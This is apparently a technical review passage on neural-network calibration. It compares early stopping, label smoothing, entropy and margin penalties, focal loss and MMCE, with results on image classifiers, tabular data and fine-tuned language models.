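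| | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Accuracy | Cross-entropy after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.014 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

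Compared with ordinary stopping, the new rule lowers the loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100, 2% to 4% on CIFAR-10, and almost nothing on SVHN. These gains are modest, but the rule requires almost no extra work for anyone who already trains to the end.

The gains on the two datasets also seem to have different sources. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1% and its Brier score fell from 0.080 to 0.074, while ECE hardly changed. This looks like better class separation, which stopping on the Brier score achieved just as well. On CIFAR-100, accuracy and the Brier score stayed almost the same, but ECE after scaling fell from 0.019 to 0.016. Part of that gain may come from stopping at a point where a single temperature can correct the model's confidence more fully. None of these metrics directly measures how often the model is confidently wrong.

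The second set of experiments covered 196 tabular datasets (rows of numbers and categories, as in a spreadsheet) with 1,000 to 100,000 examples each. Berta and colleagues tested two neural networks and XGBoost, a popular method that builds decision trees one after another. They tried 30 settings for each method and used the stopping measure to choose the settings as well as the epoch. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, the new rule lowered the loss in most cases, and its largest increases in loss were much smaller than its largest reductions. On smaller datasets the results were too noisy to favour either rule, and the advantage became clear only at around 10,000 examples, which left 1,600 for validation.

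On tabular data, stopping on accuracy often gave a poor cross-entropy even after temperature scaling. On average, the chosen epoch was earliest with cross-entropy, later with the Brier score, and late with accuracy. The new rule often beat ordinary stopping on AUROC too, but that AUROC measured how well the probabilities separated the classes, not how well they separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

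### Confidence as length, skill as direction

A simple mathematical model shows why nothing forces the two errors to reach their lowest points together. Berta and colleagues consider two equally common classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with opposite means, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The true probability of the first class is then $\sigma(w^{*\top}x)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $w^* = 2\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ predicts $\sigma(w^\top x)$, and two numbers determine how well it does:

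$$\text{confidence level} = \|w\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}, \qquad \text{skill} = a_w = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w^*}{\|w\|_\Sigma}$$

The confidence level is the length of the weight vector $w$, adjusted for the spread of the data. Skill measures how closely $w$ points in the true direction. Doubling $w$ doubles the confidence level and leaves skill unchanged.

The error rate is $\Phi(-a_w/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Like refinement error, it depends only on skill. Calibration error is zero exactly when the confidence level equals skill. For example, a classifier with a skill of 2 gets 16% of cases wrong. If its confidence level is 4, its logits are twice as large as they should be, and halving them makes it perfectly calibrated without changing any answers. In this model, temperature scaling removes all calibration error.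 In real networks it does so only approximately, because their logits don't follow such simple distributions.

Training can change the direction and length of the weight vector at different rates. To study this, Berta and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty on large weights, which plays a role similar to training time, and let the number of examples and the number of features grow together. When most features were about equally informative, calibration error nearly always reached its minimum first, as it does in image networks. When a few good features were hidden among many poor ones, refinement error reached its minimum first. In that case, the best classifier to keep was still underconfident, so the correction had to raise its confidence. Choosing by refinement error lowered the final loss by 2% in one worked case. The theory predicts a reduction of up to 25% in extreme cases where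 the two minima are far apart, well above the average gains on images.

### Can early stopping recover the true probabilities?

Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, prove that in principle it can. They study networks with one hidden layer, trained on two-class data with cross-entropy. The data can follow almost any distribution, including one with unpredictable labels. As the number of examples, the width of the network and the training time grow together, the early-stopped network's probabilities $\hat p(x)$ approach the true ones $p(x)$. The link between loss and probabilities is the inequality

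$$2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat p(x) - p(x))^2\bigr] \le \text{expected loss} - \text{lowest possible expected loss}$$

so a network whose loss is nearly optimal must also have nearly correct probabilities. This is a stronger guarantee than calibration, since a constant prediction of 0.5 can be calibrated while being wrong about every single input.

The guarantee requires a network width of around $1/\epsilon^8$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible loss on noisy data, even if one knows how far the weights should move from their starting values. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, that means about 100 million hidden units, ignoring constants. Ji and colleagues also show that, with a single input feature, a rule that fits every noisy label and behaves reasonably between the training points must do poorly on new data, but they don't prove that early stopping is necessary.

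*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that training indefinitely harms a simpler kind of model, logistic regression, when the labels are noisy and there are at least as many features as examples. The weights keep growing, the expected loss on new data becomes infinite, and the gap between predicted and true probabilities never closes. With the right stopping time, that gap shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows. However, finding the stopping time in the proof requires knowing the true weights, so the theorem doesn't show how to choose it in practice.

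Rescaling the weights afterwards would not always repair the damage from overtraining. For a broad class of these problems, Wu and colleagues prove that any classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error rate, while an early-stopped one needs only polynomially many. Rescaling doesn't change the error rate, so overtraining must have harmed the direction of the weights as well as their length. Wu and colleagues also show that early stopping works much like a penalty on large weights. With matching settings, the two methods give weight vectors at most 45 degrees apart, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415.

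### Fine-tuning language models for fewer epochs

The evidence on language models is more limited. Most studies track confidence during training without testing a stopping rule, and many don't measure calibration.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct results, from language models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. In Llama3-8B, ECE on validation data was lowest early in fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Two image networks showed the same pattern. Because the comparison starts from the early version with the lowest ECE, later versions are bound to look worse. Stopping too soon can also hurt. One image network had its lowest ECE at epoch 60 of 200, but at epoch 40 it was less accurate and worse calibrated than at epoch 60 or at the end.

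Xie and colleagues train a model to the end, rather than simply keeping the early version, but penalize it for moving away from the early version's probabilities. They hope to get the accuracy of full training without the overconfidence.

The evidence is much less clear when models write free text. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found no sign that training for fewer epochs reliably helps a model's confidence pick out its bad outputs. The study fine-tuned six language models on translation, question answering and mathematics, and tested 12 ways of reading confidence from token probabilities or from agreement between samples. It scored how well confidence ranked outputs by quality, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The ranking got worse from the first epoch to the last in 110 of 216 combinations, but only two of those declines were statistically significant. In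 a separate ten-epoch test, one extra epoch lowered the score by as much as 0.290, but this was the largest drop among many comparisons and mainly shows how unstable these rankings can be.

Two other studies give indirect evidence. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested models on four customer datasets from Baseten, the company where they work. After about two epochs, validation loss began to rise, while the judged quality of outputs stopped improving and the models became worse at following general instructions. Growing overconfidence would make loss rise while quality stayed flat, but other problems could also cause this. At least on these tasks, stopping at the lowest loss would not have lowered output quality.

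*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to answer math problems directly. With more epochs, the model's first answer was right more often, but the chance of at least one right answer in 256 or more attempts fell. A likely reason is that the model put nearly all its probability on one answer, so when that answer was wrong, further attempts mostly repeated it.

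### Stopping reinforcement learning sooner

The drawback of stopping early is clearer in reinforcement learning, because accuracy is often still rising. In their Qwen3-8B run, Ma and colleagues also found that as average confidence rose, the variance of confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. This uniformity makes it harder to use confidence to tell doubtful answers from reliable ones.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar change in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training with GRPO, the model gave right responses higher probabilities than wrong ones. Training raised both and narrowed the gap. The narrower gap is a bad sign for AUROC but doesn't prove that it got worse, since right responses could still rank above wrong ones as often as before. The size of the effect didn't depend only on the number of training steps. A small bonus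 for keeping the model's probabilities spread out reduced the overconfidence, and a penalty for spreading them out increased it.

The training algorithm can matter even more. In their simulation with random outcomes, Bereket and Leskovec measured an ECE of 0.239 and an AUROC of 0.750 with standard GRPO. When they removed the division by the standard deviation, ECE fell to 0.002 and AUROC rose to 0.823, while accuracy stayed at 75.1%. A developer using standard GRPO could limit miscalibration by stopping sooner, but removing the division allowed training to run to the end with almost none.

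## What does label smoothing do, and what does it cost?

Label smoothing changes the training targets so that very large logits raise the loss rather than lower it, whereas early stopping ends training before the logits grow too large. Label smoothing needs almost no extra code and usually improves calibration, but in image classifiers it also makes confidence a less reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

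### A target that the model can reach

With $K$ classes and smoothing strength $\alpha$, the target for class $k$ is

$$y_k^{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the right class and 0.01 for each wrong one. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these targets, which happens when the right class's logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln(0.91/0.01) = \ln 91$, or about 4.5. Plain cross-entropy has no such stopping point:

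| Logit gap | Confidence | Plain cross-entropy | Smoothed cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.90 |

Widening the gap from 4.5 to 10 brings the plain loss close to zero but nearly doubles the smoothed loss, because each wrong class then has a probability of 0.00005, well below its target of 0.01.

Smoothed cross-entropy isn't a proper scoring rule for the real labels, because the expected loss is lowest when the model gives a class with true probability $q$ a probability of $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha/K$. In the ten-class example, the loss is lowest at 0.55 when the true probability is 0.6. A model trained with smoothing would therefore be underconfident even with unlimited data. Smoothing improves calibration when it cancels out overconfidence from other causes, so $\alpha$ has to be about the right size.

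Too much smoothing can leave a network worse calibrated than no smoothing. In *The Devil is in the Margin*, Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues varied $\alpha$ for a 50-layer network on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. ECE was 0.037 without smoothing and 0.032 at $\alpha = 0.05$, but it rose to 0.065 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.180 at $\alpha = 0.3$. Accuracy stayed between 65% and 66% throughout, so ECE probably rose because confidence fell well below accuracy.

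### Other ways to limit the logits

Label smoothing is the same as adding a penalty to ordinary cross-entropy. Splitting the target into its two parts gives

$$L_{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,(-\log p_y) + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (-\log p_k)$$

The first part is cross-entropy. The average in the second part equals $D_{\text{KL}}(u \,\|\, p) + \log K$, where $u$ is the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second part therefore pulls the model towards giving every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of that pull.

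Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, penalize confidence more directly. They subtract a multiple of the entropy $H(p)$, which is large when the probabilities are spread out:

$$L = -\log p_y - \beta H(p)$$

The entropy penalty also pulls predictions towards the uniform distribution $u$, because $-H(p) = D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, u) - \log K$, but it takes the divergence in the opposite direction from label smoothing. This matters for very confident predictions because label smoothing's penalty grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero, while the entropy penalty is at most $\beta \log K$ above its minimum.

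The entropy penalty still limits the logit gap. If the wrong classes share their probability equally, setting the gradient to zero gives $\beta\, p_y\, g = 1$, where $g$ is the gap. At $\beta = 0.1$, the setting Pereyra and colleagues found best on CIFAR-10, the ideal gap is about 10, which gives a confidence of 0.9996. Matching label smoothing's gap of 4.5 would take a $\beta$ of about 0.24. A setting of 0.1 therefore limits confidence much less with the entropy penalty than with label smoothing.

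Pereyra and colleagues compared label smoothing with an entropy penalty on six benchmarks covering images, text, translation and speech. They were trying to improve predictions rather than calibration. Neither method was best on every benchmark. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 7.04% with neither method, 6.89% with label smoothing and 6.77% with the entropy penalty. Label smoothing did slightly better than the penalty on one of the speech tests.

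Both penalties apply at every logit gap, including small ones that don't indicate overconfidence. Liu and colleagues propose a penalty that starts only when the gap exceeds a margin $m$:

$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\bigl(0,\; \max_j z_j - z_k - m\bigr)$$

With a margin of 6, logits of 4, 2 and 1 incur no penalty, and doubling them to 8, 4 and 2 still incurs none. Doubling them again to 16, 8 and 4 gives gaps of 8 and 12 from the largest logit, which exceed the margin by 2 and 6. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.8. Pereyra and colleagues had tried a similar penalty that applied only when entropy fell below a threshold. It sped up training, but the threshold was another setting to tune, so they mostly used the penalty without one.

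The margin gave the lowest ECE in these tests from Liu and colleagues:

| | Cross-entropy | Entropy penalty | Label smoothing | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Bird species, ResNet-101 | 0.068 | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.028 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.228 | 0.230 | 0.081 | 0.054 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to label smoothing. Liu and colleagues chose $m$ using validation data but took $\alpha = 0.05$ for label smoothing from earlier papers, although their Tiny-ImageNet results show how much $\alpha$ matters. The margin's advantage on CIFAR-10 also depends on how the images are binned. It is much smaller when every bin holds the same number of images, with a calibration error of 0.032 for the margin and 0.039 for label smoothing.

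### The case for better calibration

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing to make image classifiers more accurate. The claim that it also improves calibration goes back to Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, who compared it with temperature scaling on three tasks. The table gives the ECE for each:

| | Neither | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
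|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| English–German translation, next token | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

Label smoothing removed most of the miscalibration in two of the three tasks and half of it in the third, ImageNet, where Müller and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ extensively. Temperature scaling did slightly better in all three and didn't require retraining the model.

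In the translation experiments, the smoothed model produced better translations and was better calibrated than the ordinary model, but its cross-entropy was worse. Müller and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on both models, and the ordinary one had lower cross-entropy at every setting. Choosing the best temperature removes much of the calibration error, so the remaining difference suggests that smoothing increased refinement error.

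They also found that smoothing discards information about how classes resemble one another. An ordinary classifier might give one poodle a slightly higher probability of being a fish than another. Smoothing sets the same target for every wrong class, so the network learns to give all poodles about the same probability of being a fish. This harms *distillation*, in which a small "student" network learns to copy the probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. Replacing dropout with label smoothing lowered the teacher's error rate to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%.

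### Why errors become harder to reject

Confidence is commonly used for selective classification, which means accepting the most confident answers and sending the rest to a person. The share of answers accepted is the *coverage*. Zhu and colleagues noticed that label smoothing could harm the ranking of answers by confidence, which this method relies on. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) then tested this more widely and proposed an explanation in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*.

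Smoothing harms the ranking of predictions because real models fit some inputs much better than others, and smoothing affects the two groups differently. A model that learned the smoothed probabilities exactly would rank its predictions as well as before. In the ten-class example, smoothing turns a true probability $q$ into $0.9q + 0.01$, which leaves the order of any two predictions unchanged.

During training, the push on each logit equals the target minus the model's current probability. Suppose a ten-class model gives its top class a probability of 0.9. The push on that class's logit is then:

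| | Plain cross-entropy | Smoothing of 0.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class is right | +0.10 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Top class is wrong | −0.90 | −0.89 | +0.01 |

Smoothing holds the top logit down when the prediction is right and has almost no effect when it is wrong. For an input whose label is uncertain, Xia and colleagues write the extra downward push as

$$\alpha\,(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

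where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the true probability that the model's answer is wrong. For two inputs that both have a confidence of 0.9, the push is 0.085 if the chance of error is 5% and 0.04 if it is 50%. The safer prediction therefore loses more confidence than the riskier one. The effect is also proportional to $\alpha$, so stronger smoothing should do more damage.

This argument compares single training steps, so it doesn't prove where training ends up, but the trained networks show the expected pattern. Among test predictions with the same confidence, the smoothed models had larger top logits on wrong answers than on right ones, while ordinary models had roughly equal top logits on both.

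For the main experiments, Xia and colleagues trained two ImageNet classifiers and a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They varied only $\alpha$ and left out other training techniques that alter the labels. Smoothing often made the models slightly more accurate when they had to answer everything, but worse when they could reject doubtful answers. To achieve an error rate of 1% among accepted answers, the smoothed ImageNet models had to reject nearly everything. In one street scene, both the ordinary and smoothed networks mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the smoothed one was highly confident.

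The next table comes from a test that mixed ImageNet photographs with drawings of the same classes and accepted the most confident 10% of answers. It gives the error rate among the accepted photographs (the rate among the drawings was much higher):

| Smoothing | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 3.3% |

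The smoothed models made more errors even though they accepted fewer photographs. Label smoothing also worsened the ranking in smaller experiments on CIFAR-100, film reviews and two tabular datasets. The effect was weaker on the tabular data, possibly because the networks fitted those simple datasets well.

Label smoothing is so common on ImageNet that some papers don't mention using it. Xia and colleagues found it in the training code for several well-known models, including EfficientNet, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt. Its use may help explain why earlier studies found that some highly accurate classifiers were poor at rejecting their own errors. It could also have contributed to ConvNeXt's underconfidence in the tests by Hekler and colleagues.

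### Repairing the ranking

Much of the lost ranking is recoverable because the logits still contain information that the softmax confidence leaves out. Cattelan and Silva had proposed *logit normalization*, which ranks answers by

$$\frac{\max_k z_k}{\bigl(\sum_k |z_k|^p\bigr)^{1/p}}$$

instead of by the largest probability. They first subtract the average logit from each logit and choose $p$ on validation data.

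Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same confidence, 0.84, as logits of 6, 4 and 3. With $p = 2$ and without subtracting the average logit, the normalized scores are 0.87 and 0.77. The method therefore lowers the rank of predictions with larger top logits, which are more often wrong in smoothed models. Subtracting the average would give both examples the same score. But in the networks that Xia and colleagues tested, the average logit was close to zero and the largest few logits varied much more than the others, so the method still worked.

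Normalization brought the smoothed models close to the ordinary ones at rejecting errors and preserved the smoothed models' gains in accuracy. It made little difference to the ordinary models, whose top logits carried no extra information about errors. In one street scene, a large mislabelled area still ranked high after normalization. The normalized score is not a probability, so a user who needs calibrated confidence has to convert it first.

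Logit normalization can recover information that relabelling can't, because it uses all the logits rather than only the final confidence.

### Label smoothing in language models

For a language model, every token in a training response is a classification problem with the whole vocabulary as its classes. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* fine-tuned three base models on three sets of instructions and responses, with and without a smoothing of 0.1. On MMLU, the ECE changed as follows:

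| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. ECE also fell in every comparison on two other multiple-choice tests. However, one set of results on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, looks like a copying error because the published numbers for Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 2B after training on Alpaca are identical to three decimal places.

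These improvements are large for such a simple change, but they are only in calibration. The results on image classifiers are an obvious reason to check whether smoothing also changed the models' AUROC.

Smoothing didn't help all models equally. In the Llama 3 family, the benefit was clear at 8 billion parameters but much smaller at 3 billion and 1 billion. The proposed reason is that small models with large vocabularies can't easily become overconfident. A language model's last layer turns a list of $D$ numbers (its *hidden size*) into one logit for each of the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary. If those numbers and the layer's weights stay within fixed limits, the largest possible gap between the top logit and the rest is roughly $\rho\sqrt{D}$, where $\rho$ depends on the limits. The highest possible confidence is then about

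$$\frac{1}{1 + (|V|-1)\,e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}}}$$

For example, with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and an invented value of $\rho = 0.25$, a model with a hidden size of 4,096 can reach a confidence of 0.97, but one with a hidden size of 2,048 can reach only 0.24. Cutting the smaller model's vocabulary to 32,000 tokens raises its limit to 0.72. Smoothing has little to correct in a model that can't put much probability on one token.

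The weak point of this theory is that training can change $\rho$, so a small model could make up for its hidden size with larger weights. Gemma 2 2B also does not fit the theory. It has a hidden size of 2,304 and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, yet it was the most overconfident model in the table and gained the most from smoothing. The paper attributes this to a feature that caps the model's logits, but a cap should make extreme confidence harder to reach. Small Llama models did benefit less from smoothing in the experiments, but the explanation is still uncertain.

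Smoothing can also take a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. Efficient versions of cross-entropy avoid storing the full table of logits, but some of them don't support smoothing, because it needs the sum of all the logits for each token. For 8,192 tokens and Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary, a standard implementation with smoothing used 28,000 MB of memory. The paper's own implementation used 1,164 MB and was faster.

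Smoothing also helped in the 42-language test where Huang and colleagues had found overconfidence after instruction tuning. With a smoothing strength of 0.1, Gemma 2 2B's ECE was about 0.04 after training on either OpenHermes or Tulu 3, slightly below the base model's. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE fell from about 0.07 to between 0.03 and 0.04. Mistral-7B was less overconfident without smoothing, and its ECE fell by only 0.01 to 0.02.

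The gains were less consistent on a harder test in 29 languages with up to ten options per question. Gemma 2 2B's ECE fell from 0.171 to 0.087 after training on OpenHermes, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 0.159 to 0.153, even though its accuracy rose from 26% to 35%. Huang and colleagues also warn that heavy smoothing can reduce accuracy, so developers need to tune its strength.

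## How do losses designed to prevent confident errors work?

Label smoothing softens the training targets by the same amount whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Focal loss, the best-known structured objective, works almost entirely by changing how training treats right answers, even though structured objectives appear to target confident errors more directly. Several others stop helping once a network has memorized its training set.

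### Focal loss

Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017 for object detection, where easy examples can swamp the hard ones. It multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the probability of the right class grows:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_y)^\gamma \log p_y$$

An exponent $\gamma$ of 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. With an exponent of 3, the two losses compare as follows:

| Probability of the right class | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Push relative to cross-entropy |
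|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.47 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.58 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |

The last column shows how hard each example pushes on the weights of the network's last layer. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient there by

$$g(p_y, \gamma) = (1-p_y)^\gamma - \gamma\, p_y (1-p_y)^{\gamma-1} \log p_y$$

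Raising the right class's probability from 0.9 to 1 lowers cross-entropy loss by 0.105, but lowers focal loss with an exponent of 3 by only 0.0001, so extra certainty brings almost no gain. A confident error has a slightly lower loss under focal loss than under cross-entropy. Its gradient is only 11% larger, and the increase never exceeds about 29% for any prediction.

Focal loss also doesn't distinguish confident errors from uncertain ones, because it depends only on the right class's probability. In a ten-class problem, a probability of 0.01 for the right class could mean 0.99 on a single wrong class or 0.11 on each of the nine, and the loss is 4.47 in both cases. Wang and Golebiowski (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Calibration using Meta-Regularization*, mention a later variant, dual focal loss, that also takes the right class's strongest competitor into account.

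Mukhoti and colleagues explain the effect on calibration through entropy. For exponents of at least 1, $(1-p_y)^\gamma \ge 1 - \gamma p_y$, and therefore

$$L_{\text{focal}} \;\ge\; -\log p_y + \gamma\, p_y \log p_y \;\ge\; -\log p_y - \gamma H(p)$$

The right-hand side is the entropy-penalized loss of Pereyra and colleagues, so focal loss is an upper bound on a loss that favours spread-out probabilities. The bound is loose. For example, with two classes and a probability of 0.9 on the correct one, the focal loss is 0.0001 and the right-hand side is −0.87. The two losses also have different minima. The entropy-penalized loss, like label smoothing, is lowest at a finite gap between the logits, whereas focal loss on a single labelled example keeps falling until the probability of the correct class reaches 1. Focal loss greatly slows the growth of the logits but never reverses it.

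### How an improper loss can improve calibration

*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that focal loss is not strictly proper for any exponent above 0. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) illustrates this with 100 identical training inputs, 80 of them positive. The best prediction is 0.8 under cross-entropy but just over 0.62 under focal loss with an exponent of 2.

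The distortion has an exact formula. If $\eta_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ and $q_k$ is the model's, the expected focal loss is lowest when $\eta_k\, g(q_k,\gamma)/q_k$ is the same for every class. The true probabilities are therefore

$$\eta_k = \frac{q_k / g(q_k,\gamma)}{\sum_j q_j / g(q_j,\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma = 2$ and predictions of 0.627 and 0.373, the ratios $q/g$ are about 1.754 and 0.437, which gives a probability of 0.80 for the first class. The formula never changes which class has the highest probability, so the distortion does not affect the predicted class.

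Charoenphakdee and colleagues also prove that a model that minimizes the expected focal loss is underconfident whenever its top probability is above 0.5 and below 1. It can be overconfident when there are many classes and none is clearly the most likely. They found such cases with as few as five classes, but only at exponents of 0.03 or less.

Focal loss often improves calibration in practice, and a result from Komisarenko and Kull suggests why. They show that focal loss equals a proper loss applied after a fixed step that raises confidence. Training with focal loss therefore amounts to training a network with this step at the end and then removing the step before use. With the step, the network would probably be overconfident on new data, as networks trained with proper losses often are. Removing the step lowers the network's confidence, which may roughly offset the overconfidence.

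With two classes, the extra step is almost the same as multiplying the logits by a constant. The best-fitting constant is about $0.95\gamma + 0.85$, and the probabilities it gives differ from those of the extra step by less than 0.001. For an exponent of $\gamma = 3$, the constant is 3.7, so a confidence of 0.98 with the step becomes about 0.74 without it. The approximation is less accurate with three or four classes.

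The exponent in focal loss behaves much like a temperature that the developer picks before knowing how overconfident the network will be. Focal loss still differs from cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling, because the proper loss inside it has a different shape from cross-entropy, so training can arrive at different weights.

### Choosing the exponent

Mukhoti and colleagues choose exponents that make the gradient larger than cross-entropy's when the right class has a low probability and smaller otherwise. They use 5 when that probability is under 0.2 and 3 when it is higher. This strengthens the gradient only modestly for the worst errors, to 1.17 times cross-entropy's at a probability of 0.01.

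They warn that at exponents of 7 or more, the gradient nearly vanishes by the time the correct class reaches a probability of 0.5, so training stalls while predictions are still uncertain. This limit doesn't seem to hold everywhere, since Komisarenko and Kull cite a study in which an exponent of 10 gave the best log loss and ECE.

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the losses on images and text. These are the ECE figures without any later correction:

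| | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Label smoothing | Focal, exponent 3 | Focal, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.175 | 0.065 | 0.078 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.044 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.179 | 0.136 | 0.048 | 0.087 | 0.069 |
| Film reviews | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.161 | 0.092 |

Focal loss did very well on the images, with error rates close to those of cross-entropy. The Brier score did nearly as well, even though it caps the penalty for a confident error and cross-entropy doesn't. Like focal loss, the Brier score gives little reward for extra certainty. With two classes, raising the correct class's probability from 0.9 to 1 lowers the Brier score by only 0.02. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from removing the reward for certainty on right answers, rather than from penalizing errors more heavily.

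On the film reviews, which have only two classes, focal loss made calibration worse. The network trained with an exponent of 3 was so underconfident that the best correction was to double its logits. *Meta-Calibration* (Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales, 2021) repeated the comparison three times and got a similar result, with an average ECE of 0.052 for cross-entropy and 0.092 for focal loss. Too large an exponent can also cause underconfidence on images. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues) found that a wide network trained with focal loss was underconfident on CIFAR-100.

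Mukhoti and colleagues also tried early stopping as an alternative. They kept the versions with the best validation ECE, cross-entropy and accuracy, and focal loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on both accuracy and ECE under all three criteria. Stopping the cross-entropy run at its lowest ECE improved its calibration, but its error rate was much higher.

### Penalties that estimate calibration error

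Focal loss does not measure whether confidence matches accuracy. A more direct approach adds an estimate of calibration error to the training loss. ECE itself is unsuitable because it jumps whenever a confidence moves from one bin to the next, and training requires a quantity that changes smoothly.

Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, get rid of the bins by comparing every pair of outputs in a batch. Their measure is called MMCE (maximum mean calibration error). With confidence $c$ and outcome $o$ as in the Brier score, it is

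$$\text{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} (o_i - c_i)(o_j - c_j)\, k(c_i, c_j), \qquad k(c, c') = e^{-|c - c'|/0.4}$$

The function $k$ gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. Suppose ten outputs all have a confidence of 0.95 and eight are right. Then $k$ is 1 for every pair, the average of $o - c$ is −0.15, and MMCE is 0.15, the same as ECE. Lowering all ten confidences to 0.8 reduces both measures to zero.

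Kumar and colleagues prove that the expected version of MMCE is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model and, with this $k$, never exceeds the true calibration error. They add a multiple of MMCE to cross-entropy, which increases training time by at most 10%. The penalty can preserve justified confidence. On CIFAR-10, 72% of their model's predictions had an average confidence of 99.7%, whereas a model trained with an entropy penalty put only 7% of its predictions in its top confidence group, which averaged 96.9%.

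Training batches usually contain few errors, so Kumar and colleagues got better results by giving the right and wrong outputs equal total weight. With this change, the penalty no longer measures calibration. If every output in a mixed batch has confidence $c$, the reweighted MMCE equals $|1 - 2c|$, which is zero at 0.5 however accurate the model is. The penalty can therefore pull confidence far below training accuracy, while cross-entropy pulls the other way. That may be useful when accuracy will drop on new data. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) still uses the penalty in a training objective and proposes an extension.

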